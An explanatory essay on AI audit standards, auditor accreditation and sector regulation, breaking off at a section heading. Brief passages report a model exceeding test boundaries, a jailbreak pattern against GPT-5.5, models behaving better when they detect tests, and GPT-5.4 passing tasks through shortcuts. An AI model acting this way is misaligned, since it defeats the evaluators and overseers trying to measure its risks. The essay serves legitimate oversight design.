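# AI audit standards and sector-based regulation as models for governing AI

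## What audits, auditor certification and sector regulators are

An audit is an independent examination of a system or organisation against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. Most people know the word from company accounts. In recent years researchers and governments have proposed governing artificial intelligence through audits, in which outside examiners would check AI developers, or the systems they sell, against a standard. Another proposal leaves AI to sector regulators, public authorities that each oversee one field, such as medicines, aviation or banking. A country could adopt both approaches. They matter most in places that have no general AI law, or have delayed or cut back theirs.

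The argument for audits starts with how much AI companies keep to themselves. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that AI gets less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or food supply chains. They say publishing more would not fix this, because many of the details that bear on safety are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They want auditors to see the confidential material and report conclusions that everyone else can rely on. Several of these researchers work for organisations that evaluate, certify or insure AI, so they have a stake in whether audits are adopted. The US government has begun to move in the same direction. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported that six AI companies had promised the White House to hire external auditors by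 31 December 2026, with no date by which the auditors must finish.

### The parts of an audit

Accountants worked out the general form of an audit long before AI audits existed. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes auditing rules for accountants worldwide, and its *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013) covers examinations of anything other than past financial results. "Assurance" here means the justified confidence an audit gives people who did not carry it out. In an accompanying framework, the IAASB says every such engagement needs three separate parties, a subject matter, suitable criteria, enough good evidence, and a written report.

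Suppose an AI developer states that only forty named employees can copy the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of its newest model. A bank that wants to build on the model wants to know whether this is true, so the developer hires an auditor. The developer is then the "responsible party", the auditor is the "practitioner", and the bank is one of the "intended users". The developer may also read the report, but it cannot be the only intended user. In this example the developer both hires the auditor and does the measuring that the auditor checks, but sometimes a separate party does either of these.

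The subject matter of the audit is who can actually access the weights. The developer's statement is a claim about that access, and the auditor has to find out whether the claim is wrong by enough to affect the bank's decision. Accountants call an error that large a material misstatement.

To do this the auditor needs criteria, the benchmarks against which to judge the claim. Does a contractor with a borrowed login count as an employee? Does reading the weights count as copying them? The IAASB sets five tests for suitable criteria:

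- relevance: they help the users make their decisions;
- completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably change those decisions;
- reliability: different auditors who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results;
- neutrality: they do not tilt the result;
- understandability: the users can make sense of what comes out.

The users must also be able to see the criteria. Vague expectations don't qualify as criteria, which rules out many of the promises companies make about AI. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance* (Brown, 2026) gives the example of a hiring system. An auditor can't audit the claim that the system "is fair", but can check whether its selection rates for different demographic groups stay within a set tolerance. The choice of criteria can also change the conclusion. In the IAASB's example, one company might measure customer satisfaction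 by complaints resolved and another by repeat purchases within three months.

Audit evidence has to be sufficient in quantity and appropriate in quality, and more evidence may not make up for poor quality. As a rule of thumb, the IAASB ranks evidence from outside the company above evidence from inside, and what auditors observe directly above what people tell them. In the example, the auditor would do better to try logging in from an account that should be denied access than to ask the head of security whether the login would fail. Unlike a ledger, an AI model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and, as Brown points out, the field has not settled how many outputs make a sufficient sample.

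A company can undermine an audit by withholding information, and the IAASB has rules for that. An auditor who cannot get the necessary evidence may not issue a clean conclusion. If the auditor expects at the outset that the company's limits on the work will prevent any conclusion, the auditor must decline the job as an assurance engagement, unless a law requires it. These rules would matter in AI, where, according to Brundage and colleagues, developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use non-public information.

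### How sure the auditor is

The IAASB recognises two levels of confidence. For reasonable assurance, auditors assess where the claim might be materially wrong, study the company's internal controls, and gather enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level. They then state an opinion in positive form, for instance that the company "has complied, in all material respects" with a given law. For limited assurance, they do less work, focus on areas where an error is likely, and accept a higher risk of being wrong. They state this conclusion in negative form, saying that "nothing has come to our attention" to suggest that the company has not complied.

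A hurried reader could easily take the negative wording of a conclusion at the lower level, limited assurance, to mean that everything is in order, when it may mean only that the auditor did not check much. Criteria that are unsuitable for reasonable assurance are also unsuitable for limited assurance, and the size of error that counts as material is the same for both.

Reasonable assurance is well short of certainty because auditors test samples, use judgement and rely mostly on evidence that is persuasive rather than conclusive. They may also accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them. Brundage and colleagues want stronger assurance to be available for frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems and those close behind them. They propose four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from AAL-1, where auditors rely heavily on what the company provides, to AAL-4,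 where they could rule out materially significant deception by the company. They judge that the best current practice reaches only AAL-1 and that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible.

Audits also differ in who does the measuring. In an "attestation engagement", someone else, often the company, measures and the auditor checks the result, while in a "direct engagement" the auditor does the measuring. For an AI model, this is roughly the difference between checking the developer's test scores and running the tests.

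### First, second and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), from two international standards organisations, gives the standard definitions of the terms engineers and product testers use for who does the checking. Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that something meets set requirements. A first-party check comes from the maker, or from an outside consultant working on the maker's behalf and under its control. A second-party check comes from someone with a user's interest in the product, such as a buyer. A third-party check comes from a person or body that is independent of the maker and has no user's interest in the product.

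Many "external" tests of AI models are hard to classify under these definitions, because outsiders run them on terms that the developer has largely set. ISO/IEC count regulators as second parties because they act for the people who use the product. An independent audit and an inspection by a sector regulator are therefore different kinds of check, even when the auditor and the regulator ask for the same files.

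ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, without mentioning money. Usually, the audited company chooses and pays its auditor, an arrangement called the auditee-pays model. Brundage and colleagues think the field should urgently explore alternatives to it.

### The chain of trust behind a kettle

Someone has to vouch for the auditors who vouch for products. Electric kettles are covered by a well-developed system for this. It is based on a standard that the IEC publishes for household appliances that heat liquids (IEC, 2024), which limits surface temperature, sets strength requirements for kettle handles, and includes a spillage test that uses salt water. A laboratory runs the tests. A certifier then reviews the results and issues a certificate, which is a third party's written statement that the kettle meets the standard.

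An accreditation body sits above the certifier and formally recognises that laboratories and certifiers are competent and impartial. In Britain this is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), whose work the Department for Business and Trade's *Accreditation* describes as "checking the checkers". UKAS holds each kind of checker to a separate standard, listing ISO/IEC 17025 for laboratories, 17065 for product certifiers, 17021-1 for management system certifiers, and 17024 for those who certify people. The government, at the top, appoints UKAS as the only national accreditation body and must monitor it regularly. UKAS must also undergo peer evaluation.

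The chain of certification and accreditation is weaker than it looks to a shopper. Under the European Union's *Directive 2014/35/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), which covers household voltages, the maker of a kettle declares "on his sole responsibility" that it meets the rules. None of the directive's procedures requires a notified body, the EU's term for an organisation that a member state has designated to do third-party checks, so outside certification of a kettle is optional there. UKAS also gets most of its income from fees paid by the bodies it accredits. The Department for Business and Trade acknowledges complaints from British certifiers that more and more organisations offer unaccredited certificates.

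AI has pieces of this chain.

| Link | Electric kettle in Britain | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | IEC 60335-2-15 | ISO/IEC 42001 for how an organisation manages AI; few agreed criteria for how a system behaves |
| Tester | Laboratory, under ISO/IEC 17025 | Evaluation groups and audit firms, often on one-off contracts |
| Certifier | Product certifier, under ISO/IEC 17065 | Certifiers for ISO/IEC 42001; early schemes for system behaviour |
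| Accreditation body | UKAS | Accreditation for management-system certifiers; a proposal for frontier AI auditors |
| Government | Appoints and monitors UKAS | A proposal for an officially backed "auditor of auditors" |

The most complete part is ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, which covers how an organisation runs its processes but not how its products perform. Brown notes that a certified company can still deploy a hiring model with biased outputs. Brown runs an AI audit firm and has an interest in selling checks on product performance, but some experience supports the complaint about missing criteria. Brown reports that when auditors examined very large online platforms under EU law, they could handle the questions about procedure but had to write their own criteria for how the algorithms behaved.

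There is also a shortage of people who are trained in assurance and can test a model. Auditors who cannot test a model may bring in outside experts, under rules that the IAASB (2026) has amended for engagements beginning on or after 15 December 2026. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for frontier AI auditors and a non-profit body with the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation.

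They take that body from American finance, where the chain is complete. According to *Financial Assurance* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications and information agency (NTIA), one private board writes the accounting standards that companies must follow. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board writes the standards for auditing those companies, and it registers, inspects and punishes audit firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, oversees both boards. This division is useful to keep in mind for AI, because people use "audit standard" in two senses. Such a standard always sets out how an auditor works, but sometimes it also sets the criteria that the audited company must meet, which in American finance is a separate board's job.

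### General frameworks and sector regulators

A general framework, which lawyers also call horizontal regulation, is a single AI law or set of rules that applies across all sectors. The EU AI Act, amended in 2026, is an example. Sector regulation does not require an AI law. The aviation authority deals with AI in aircraft and the banking supervisor with AI in lending, each using its existing powers, sometimes with additions.

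A hospital might use a tool that reads chest scans and flags possible tumours. A small software company sells the tool, which it built on a general-purpose model rented from a large AI developer. The medical device regulator would examine what the seller claims the tool can do, how many tumours it misses and how doctors use it. This regulator knows medicine and can compare the tool with others on the market, but it has much less power over the developer, which sells no medical device and might update the model without knowing that a hospital depends on it.

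An authority under a general framework could regulate the developer directly, setting security or testing duties that protect the hospital and every bank and airline renting the same model. It probably would not know how many missed tumours are too many. An auditor could work for either authority, and could examine the developer, the tool or the hospital's use of it. A good result in one of these audits is weak evidence about the others.

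People who answered the NTIA's call for comments disagreed along these lines. Morningstar, an investment research company, thought new AI rules might be unnecessary because existing financial regulations were broad enough to cover AI products. Another idea in the comments was a federal regulator with authority across sectors.

Using audit standards or sector regulation to govern AI raises three questions. The first is what an audit standard must specify so that two competent auditors would examine the same things and mean the same by "pass". The second is who certifies the auditors, by what criteria, and with what power to revoke a bad auditor's certification. The third is how sector regulators could take over the oversight of AI, what powers and staff they would need, and who would then deal with the developers of general-purpose models.

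### What the evidence can show

Audit standards and sector-based rules for AI are mostly new or still only proposed, so no single kind of evidence settles much. Proposals show what their writers want, and legal texts show what an authority is allowed to do, but neither shows whether the rules would work. Some of the people writing proposals would also earn their living from what they propose. Experiments are better evidence of cause and effect. A researcher can pay some auditors differently from others and compare their reports, but the auditors in the experiment may be inspecting something very unlike an AI company.

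Regimes already in force are the closest thing to a real test. Their published audit reports show that companies complied with the duty to publish, but finding out whether anyone was safer as a result takes further work, and there is seldom a similar place without the rule for comparison. Older regimes in medicine or finance have longer records, but they cover products that change more slowly than AI models do. Surveys and interviews give the views of auditors and officials, including things they would never put in a formal report, though those who reply may differ from those who do not. Case reports can trace a failure of oversight step by step and show which check failed, but they cannot give the failure rate, because investigators rarely write up cases where the same check worked.

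## What an AI audit standard would need to specify

Researchers have proposed many ways to audit AI but agree on few of the details. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of work on auditing whole AI systems, counts more than 28 approaches aimed at 33 qualities. Fewer than 5% of the studies refer to an established standard or certification, over half do not define the auditor's role, and about two thirds of the audits are only concepts or proposals.

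The missing details will matter soon. Stan reports that the six companies that promised the White House they would hire auditors have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for their safety controls in place, a month longer than they have to hire the auditors. The auditors could therefore arrive before the companies have finished writing the rules that an auditor would most naturally check.

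Brundage and colleagues have made the fullest proposal for what an AI audit standard should specify. Under their eight principles, audits would cover four kinds of risk, look at the whole company, state how confident the auditor is, give the auditor deep but secure access, stay current after publication, come from independent experts, follow a rigorous process, and end in a report that outsiders can understand. The proposal is mainly for developers that keep their model weights private, and they say openly released models and businesses that build on other people's models raise different problems.

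Suppose a hospital answers patients' messages with an AI assistant that a supplier built on a developer's frontier model. The assistant has to pass any message that describes chest pain to a nurse. The hospital wants an auditor to tell it whether the assistant does this.

### What the auditor examines

Brundage and colleagues want auditors of frontier AI developers to examine the whole company, not only its models. They worry about what they call abstraction errors, in which an auditor is right about the part examined but wrong about the overall risk.

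An audit can miss risks that lie outside what the auditor tested. A developer runs many models at once, including research versions and versions adapted for particular customers, and the auditor may see only the safest ones. A system can also change while its model stays the same, when someone loosens a filter, connects a new tool or rewrites the standing instructions. Components that are safe separately may be unsafe together. For example, a model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still enable harm inside software that lets it chain many steps together. A company may also secure its public service but protect its model weights poorly, in which case a thief could run the model without any of the safeguards that the auditor tested.

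For these reasons they want the lead auditor to examine a company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance together. Hardware is included because records of how a company used its chips can reveal a training run it never announced. Examining governance helps the auditor decide how far to trust the other evidence, since a document's reliability depends partly on who wrote it and what incentives they had. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes also auditing how well staff understand their own systems, which no existing scheme does.

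The hospital would learn little about chest pain from any of this. A usable standard would also have to allow narrower audits and require every auditor to state exactly what they audited, because "we audited the assistant" is too vague if the supplier changes the assistant every fortnight. Brundage and colleagues suggest recording the model version, the safety settings and how users access the model.

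### Which risks, and against what criteria

The proposal covers four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour, such as a system permanently deleting important files; failures of information security, such as the theft of weights or user data; and harms from people's relationships with AI, such as emotional dependence or encouragement of self-harm. Brundage and colleagues compared this list with the 300 most recent entries in a public database of AI incidents. The list covered every incident except those that did not involve frontier AI, such as self-driving car incidents, and those that did not cause very significant harm.

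That is a reasonable check on whether the list misses anything common, but a database of past incidents can't contain a kind of harm that hasn't happened yet. The list also deliberately leaves out slow social changes, such as people losing skills because they rely on AI for analysis. The choice of risks affects what an auditor can skip. An auditor who checked only for compliance with two US state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, would never ask about emotional dependence, because neither law covers the fourth category.

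Audit criteria are harder to settle. Auditors could draw them from regulations, international standards, industry practice and a company's own commitments, with experts filling the gaps. But Brundage and colleagues concede that no accepted and sufficiently detailed set exists for frontier AI. They add that existing regulations mostly require companies to have some safety policy and seldom specify what it must contain.

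If an audit only checks a developer against its own policy, a developer that promises to test for five dangers and tests for four fails, while a rival that promises to test for two and does so passes. Such an audit is still useful because it catches broken promises, but a standard that required nothing more would reward companies for promising less. Brundage and colleagues mention a suggestion that governments set the level of risk that companies must stay below, and private bodies work out how. Developers are also working on criteria. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes the Appia Foundation, which OpenAI helped to found and which will try to turn international standards into practical assessment criteria. OpenAI has the technical knowledge for this work, but it also has an interest in criteria that it can meet.

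### How much the auditor may see

The argument about auditors' access took shape in January 2024, when *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt et al., 2024) sorted access into four main kinds. At the time, as far as the public knew, outside auditors of the leading models could do little more than send them inputs and read the outputs.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What this makes possible |
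|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Test sets, manual attacks |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probabilities of possible next words | Better-aimed attacks |
| White-box | Weights, the model's internal calculations, and the ability to train it further | Stronger attacks, study of the model's workings, search for hidden abilities |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, the developer's own test results | Tracing a fault to its source, checking how the developer works |

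Casper and colleagues argued that black-box testing can find inputs that cause failures but cannot show that no failures exist, because there are far too many possible inputs to try. A developer that knows the tests can also change the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw. White-box access helps with both problems. An auditor who can train the model further may find that a small number of examples brings back a harmful ability that safety training had only hidden, which matters if someone might steal the weights and retrain the model.

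They give the example of a model that flatters its users' politics. A black-box auditor can only collect conversations and look for flattery. With white-box access, the auditor can also check whether a user's political leaning is detectable in the model's internal calculations. If it is not, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to that leaning. They acknowledge that such methods are imperfect.

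*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum. Black-box auditors observe how the actual system behaves, can use the same method on any system, and pose less risk to the developer's secrets. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because neither treats black-box access as useless or as enough for everything. A standard could add a rule that ties each kind of claim to the access needed to check it. For the hospital, black-box tests can estimate how often the assistant misses chest pain in ordinary messages, but they can't establish that no message will ever make it reveal another patient's records. To check a claim that the developer trained the model without patient records, the auditor would have to see the training data, and even full access to the weights would not be a substitute.

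The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) favours "fit-for-purpose" assessments in which outsiders receive only the minimum information necessary. The forum is an industry body whose member firms build frontier models. Assessors would have to show that they can protect sensitive material before they receive any. The forum lists three uses for outsiders: confirming the developer's work, testing its claims by independent methods, and adding expertise or staff that the developer lacks. The third is useful but is not an audit, because the outsider is helping with the developer's internal testing. The forum says its report does not cover AI auditing more broadly.

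The security concern is serious because stolen weights can't be recalled and the tests themselves can go wrong. OpenAI (2026) reported that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which a model's activity went beyond the intended boundaries of a test. Some such tests deliberately lower a model's safeguards to measure its underlying capabilities. A standard that gives auditors this access therefore needs rules for containing the model as well as for keeping secrets.

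Security concerns mostly affect how auditors should get access, not whether they should get it. Casper and colleagues describe remote interfaces that would let auditors run white-box tests without being able to copy the weights, secure rooms on the developer's premises, and confidentiality contracts like those financial auditors already sign. They note that the International Atomic Energy Agency sends inspectors into nuclear facilities. They also admit that nobody has yet designed an interface that is both flexible and secure enough, partly because some outputs that look harmless would let an auditor reconstruct the weights.

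The main dispute is over who decides what information is "necessary". If the developer decides, it can narrow the audit without refusing any request outright. Brundage and colleagues propose that an independent mediator settle such disputes quickly, and that the auditor draw an adverse inference when a company refuses access without adequate justification. A standard could resolve most of these disputes by listing the default access for each type of audit and requiring the company to justify every exception in writing. Access has improved somewhat since 2024. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) notes that two testing organisations, METR and Apollo Research, have used records of its models' intermediate reasoning since GPT-5. But Brundage and colleagues found that, as of December 2025, most evaluators still had only black-box access.

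### The four assurance levels

The AI Assurance Levels combine access, time and method into a single scale. They measure how sure the auditor is, not how safe the company is, so an auditor could in principle conclude with a high level of assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

At AAL-1, the auditor examines one system. Brundage and colleagues would give the auditor black-box access to several versions of the model, a view of its written-out reasoning, the ability to turn its safety filters on and off, an overview of its other safeguards and a limited set of internal documents. The auditor runs private tests for dangerous abilities and interviews key staff about who reports to whom, but takes almost everything else on trust, including what the company says about training. Such an audit can find an ability that standard tests bring out, or a glaring conflict between a policy and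 the documents, but it cannot show whether staff do what the documents describe. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing produced no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. Brundage and colleagues admit that people in some other fields would not call this an audit.

An AAL-2 auditor examines company practice as well as one or more systems, and relies mainly on evidence gathered directly. The company hands over samples of its training logs, records of how it used its computing power, reports of past incidents, and its unredacted safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe. The auditor reruns a sample of the company's own tests, interviews staff in several departments, and checks that the model being audited is the one customers use. The auditor still has to trust that the sampled areas represent the rest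 and that the company is not actively lying. An AAL-2 audit can catch sloppiness and cherry-picked results but could miss a secret training run.

AAL-3 is closer to permanent supervision. Auditors get white-box access to all models, may examine any system or decision, and can read internal communications about safety and security as they happen. They also track what the company's chips were used for, known as compute accounting, so that a large undisclosed training run would show up as unaccounted-for computing time. Their conclusions still depend on this monitoring working and on at least one auditor being honest and competent, so a very skeptical outsider would not rely on AAL-3 when the stakes were very high.

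Brundage and colleagues borrow the idea for AAL-4 from arms control and have in mind uses such as checking a safety agreement between the United States and China. Several separately chosen teams would inspect sites at short notice, take some chips apart to look for tampering, and offer rewards to whistleblowers. Those relying on the audit would only have to trust that nobody has invented a completely new way to cheat and that well-studied cryptography has no undiscovered flaw.

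| Level | Length | Rough cost | Feasible, as judged in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | Already |
| AAL-2 | Several months or more | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

Brundage and colleagues call the costs very uncertain and make both 2027 dates conditional on significant investment starting soon. They give three reasons why the top two levels are not yet achievable. First, the auditor has to know that nothing important is missing, yet an employee can switch off a safety feature in a moment or carry model weights out of a data centre on a USB stick. Second, the information that would prove a company's honesty is often the information it most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge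 proofs are a partial solution because they let a company prove a statement about its model without revealing the model, but they still take too much computing power for practical use at this scale. Third, a system can change almost instantly, so auditors would need monitoring equipment that keeps working after they leave.

They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. That seems a sensible starting point, but they describe the levels as preliminary sketches. The levels list typical access and methods without specifying which tests an auditor must run or how many, so two auditors could both report at AAL-2 after doing quite different amounts of work.

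### Tests, sample sizes and pass marks

The number of test messages the hospital's auditor needs depends on how low a failure rate the audit must establish. If the assistant misses chest pain in a proportion p of messages, the chance that it gets through n independent messages without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the true failure rate is at least 1%, the chance of 300 clean results in a row is at most 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if the auditor sees no failures in 300 tests, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the upper limit at that confidence level is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests, provided all of them are clean.

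Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure. Whether the hospital needs a rate that low depends on how many patients write in. If 2,000 a year describe chest pain, a failure rate of 1% means 20 missed patients a year, while 1 in 10,000 means one every five years.

One failure in 300 tests is an observed rate of about 0.3%, but the 95% upper limit is about 1.6%. The assistant therefore passes a 1% threshold on the observed rate and fails it on the upper limit, so a standard has to specify which number counts. With one failure, the auditor would need 473 tests to bring the upper limit below 1%.

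The standard also has to specify how to handle repeat attempts. An assistant with a true failure rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a failure. If the supplier may try ten times, with new messages each time, and report the best run, that chance rises to about 40%. To prevent this, auditors should report every run and fix the number of tests and the pass mark before they start. Brundage and colleagues recommend registering test plans in advance for much the same reason.

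All of this arithmetic rests on assumptions. As Casper and colleagues put it, a finite number of black-box queries guarantees nothing in general "without additional assumptions". An audit standard would have to make auditors state at least these:

- **The tests resemble real use.** Patients misspell things, write in other languages, and mention the pain in their third paragraph after a question about parking. If the auditor writes 300 tidy messages that all begin "I have chest pain", the 1% limit applies to tidy messages.
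- **The system behaves the same way in the test and in use.** The hospital must be running the same version with the same instructions and filters, and the model must not behave better because it has noticed a test, which some models can do.
- **The tests are independent.** Thirty messages reworded ten times each may really be only thirty tests, and then the upper limit is about 10%, not 1%.
- **The auditor recognises a failure.** If automatic marking misses half of the failures, the true limit doubles to about 2%.

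The first assumption fails when someone is attacking the system, because attackers don't pick messages at random. They search for one that works and then reuse it. OpenAI reports that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government testing body, found a single attack pattern that got GPT-5.5 to produce forbidden content across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Three hundred failed attempts by amateurs would have given no useful upper limit on that risk. For safeguards, a standard needs to specify the attacker's skill, tools, time and money.

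Tests of what a model *can* do have the opposite weakness, since an auditor who doesn't test hard enough will underestimate the model's abilities. In one set of cyber tests that OpenAI cites, AISI raised the amount of text a model could process from 10 million to 100 million tokens (word fragments). Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. Auditors should report such a score as a lower bound, along with the token budget and the software that gave the model its tools and memory.

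Scores can also be too high. METR measures the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete at a given level of reliability. According to OpenAI, METR's first result for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had passed some tasks by exploiting shortcuts, and the estimate fell to about 6 hours once METR removed those successes. If a standard let each auditor decide whether to count such successes, auditors could get either number from the same tests.

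The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, Japan and the European Union, has already published some guidance on test design. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tells outside evaluators to define what they are measuring, calculate how many test items they need, check whether the model might have seen the questions in training, and compare automatic marking with human judgements on a sample. It does not cover agents that carry out long tasks, adversarial testing of safeguards, or how to interpret the results. Those omissions are understandable in a first document, but the missing topics make up much of what a frontier auditor would have to do.

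Finally, the auditor has to combine many results into one verdict. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) offers a prototype that rates each stage of a system's life from 1 to 4, where 1 means the auditor did not get adequate access and 2 means the system fell short of basic industry expectations. The lowest stage sets the overall rating, so a company can't make up for a bad stage with several good ones. The scale also usefully separates inadequate access from failure. However, a company that fails one stage and blocks access to another would get an overall 1, and readers would have to check the ratings for each stage to learn about the failure.

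### When a finding expires

If the assistant passes its audit in March and the supplier switches to a newer model in April, the findings may no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to list the conditions it depends on, and to lapse or drop to a lower status when any of them is no longer met. They would also match the timing of checks to how fast things change. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture once or twice a year, and review training runs, releases and serious incidents when they happen. Automatic monitoring would cover the model's day-to-day behaviour. Aviation has a similar rule, under which an organisation must seek an amendment to its approval after changes that mean it no longer meets the requirements.

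Deciding which changes to a system should require a new audit is difficult. Brundage and colleagues say that AI has no counterpart to the accountants' test of materiality, and no consensus on how much a system must change before it needs a new audit. The hospital's auditor could reasonably list a new underlying model, new instructions, a new language, or any missed patient who came to harm. A rule that cancelled the finding after every edit would be worse than no rule, because it would penalize the supplier for fixing faults. A more practical rule would be to rerun a fixed set of tests after each change and call the auditor back if the results move by more than a stated amount. The finding should also have an end date, since patients may change how they write even if the software stays the same.

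### Disputes and the report

Companies will sometimes be right to object to an audit, because the auditor may have misread a log or tested an old version. Brundage and colleagues would let the company correct facts, supply missing evidence and respond to preliminary conclusions, but only at set points in the process. The auditor would document the objections and, where appropriate, include them in the final record. Disputes the two sides can't settle would go to arbitration. Factual corrections could still turn into a negotiation over wording. Keeping both the draft and the final text on file would let later reviewers of the auditor's work see which sentences changed and why.

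The audit report would state the scope, including anything left out and whether the company had refused access to it. It would then give the level of assurance, the conclusions and any reservations, the reasoning behind them, and recommendations. OpenAI wants further detail about tests: the claim under examination, the exact system and its tools, the budget, the methods used to draw out the system's abilities, and the checks for shortcuts, refusals and leaked questions. The two lists complement each other, and the second is notable because a developer is asking for it.

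For the hospital, a good conclusion might read: "We tested this version of the assistant, with these settings, on 300 messages drawn at random from those that patients sent last winter, and found no failures. If this winter's messages are similar, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence." A reader can check and dispute this, unlike the claim that "the assistant is safe".

Brundage and colleagues would give the full audit report to the company's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The public would get a summary, with the auditor's confirmation that it was fair. In an article summarised by UK AISI, Canada's AI safety institute similarly argues for as much openness as possible about aims and methods, while withholding details that would help someone build a weapon or would spoil the test for future use.

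### The box-ticking objection

Brundage and colleagues themselves point out a problem with fixing so much in advance. They cite Goodhart's law, the observation that people who must meet a measure start to pursue the measure and neglect its purpose. If the supplier knows the 300 messages, it can tune the assistant to catch all of them, and the assistant can still miss a patient who writes that an elephant is sitting on him. Standards also take years to revise, while AI changes in months. For example, OpenAI notes that evaluators used to ask a model a question and grade the answer, but current models use tools and work through many steps, so performance now depends heavily on the setup around the model. An auditor required to use the older method could follow it exactly and still learn little about how a current model performs.

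Their first remedy is to give auditors discretion. The standard would set lasting goals, and auditors would choose their own measures and success criteria and widen the scope if they found something worrying. Companies can't prepare for tests that auditors have not yet chosen. But discretion weakens the consistency that makes a standard useful. The Frontier Model Forum complains that the lack of technical standards already makes outside assessments hard to compare, and Brundage and colleagues accept that if the rules are too loose, companies will shop for a lenient auditor.

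An audit standard can solve part of this problem with less effort by publishing its criteria but keeping the test items secret, as examiners do with a syllabus and an exam paper. Every company would then face equally hard tests without being able to rehearse them. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that NIST, the US standards agency, has begun evaluating models on blind datasets. Brundage and colleagues also propose that companies promise not to keep auditors' test questions or train on them, and that auditors consider planting marker data that could later reveal a broken promise. The hidden questions may still be the wrong ones, so auditors would need some freedom to add others.

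The second remedy, making findings expire, removes old conclusions but not old criteria. An auditor who applies the same outdated criteria every year will repeat the same mistake, so the criteria need expiry dates too. Saturation is one warning sign that is easy to measure. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises evaluators to watch for "saturated" tests, on which high-scoring models can no longer be told apart. A standard could require auditors to stop using such tests for comparisons.

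It seems most defensible to give every company the same core of hidden tests and reserve a share of the auditor's time for whatever looks most worrying. How large that share should be depends on how much auditors diverge when they use their own judgment. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring this by checking whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Without such measurements, anyone writing a standard can only guess how much discretion it can allow.

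## What published standards and agreements already require

Auditors who start work at AI companies this winter will have to use existing documents. ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. AIUC-1 covers AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using other software. The EU has commissioned standards for systems its AI Act calls high-risk, and it has a Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose models. In the United States, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Most of these do not require a supplier to show a hospital that its assistant recognises chest pain.

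### ISO/IEC 42001

ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard for AI, in December 2023. Its requirements are in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation must decide which of its activities the management system will cover, and its senior managers must adopt an AI policy. It must assess the risks of its AI systems, plan how to treat them, and consider how each AI system could affect individuals and society. It must then train its staff, carry out the plans, keep records, audit itself at planned intervals and correct the faults it finds.

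An annex lists 38 controls under nine headings, including data, the life cycle of a system, information for users, and suppliers. The organisation goes through the list and writes a "statement of applicability", which records the controls it has adopted and its reasons for leaving out the rest. One control requires the organisation to define how it will test its AI systems and by what criteria.

The company therefore sets the criteria for the model's behaviour. The hospital's supplier could decide to release any version that catches 95% of the chest-pain messages in a test. At that rate, if 2,000 patients a year write in about chest pain, the model would miss 100 of them. A certifier would check that the supplier ran the test and followed its own rule, and might ask how the 95% figure fits the supplier's risk assessment, but the standard contains no figure to compare it with.

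Before issuing a certificate, the certifier audits the organisation in two stages, first mainly on its documents and readiness, then on its practice. The organisation must correct any major nonconformity before it can be certified, but for a minor one it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting it. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance audit at least once a year. These rules come from ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems, which ISO/IEC 42006 supplements for AI.

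ISO/IEC 17021-1 also bars companies from using the certifier's mark in a way that suggests a product conforms to the standard. The certificate's scope matters too, because it may cover the department that makes the supplier's billing software and not the one that makes the assistant.

Still, good management makes other checks possible. A supplier that keeps no record of which version was running on a given day can't work out why the assistant missed a patient. Frontier developers already hold certificates of this general kind. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) note that these companies disclose ISO and other security certifications, but find little evidence that outside assurance covers company-wide governance or compliance with the companies' own safety frameworks.

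### AIUC-1 and SOC 2

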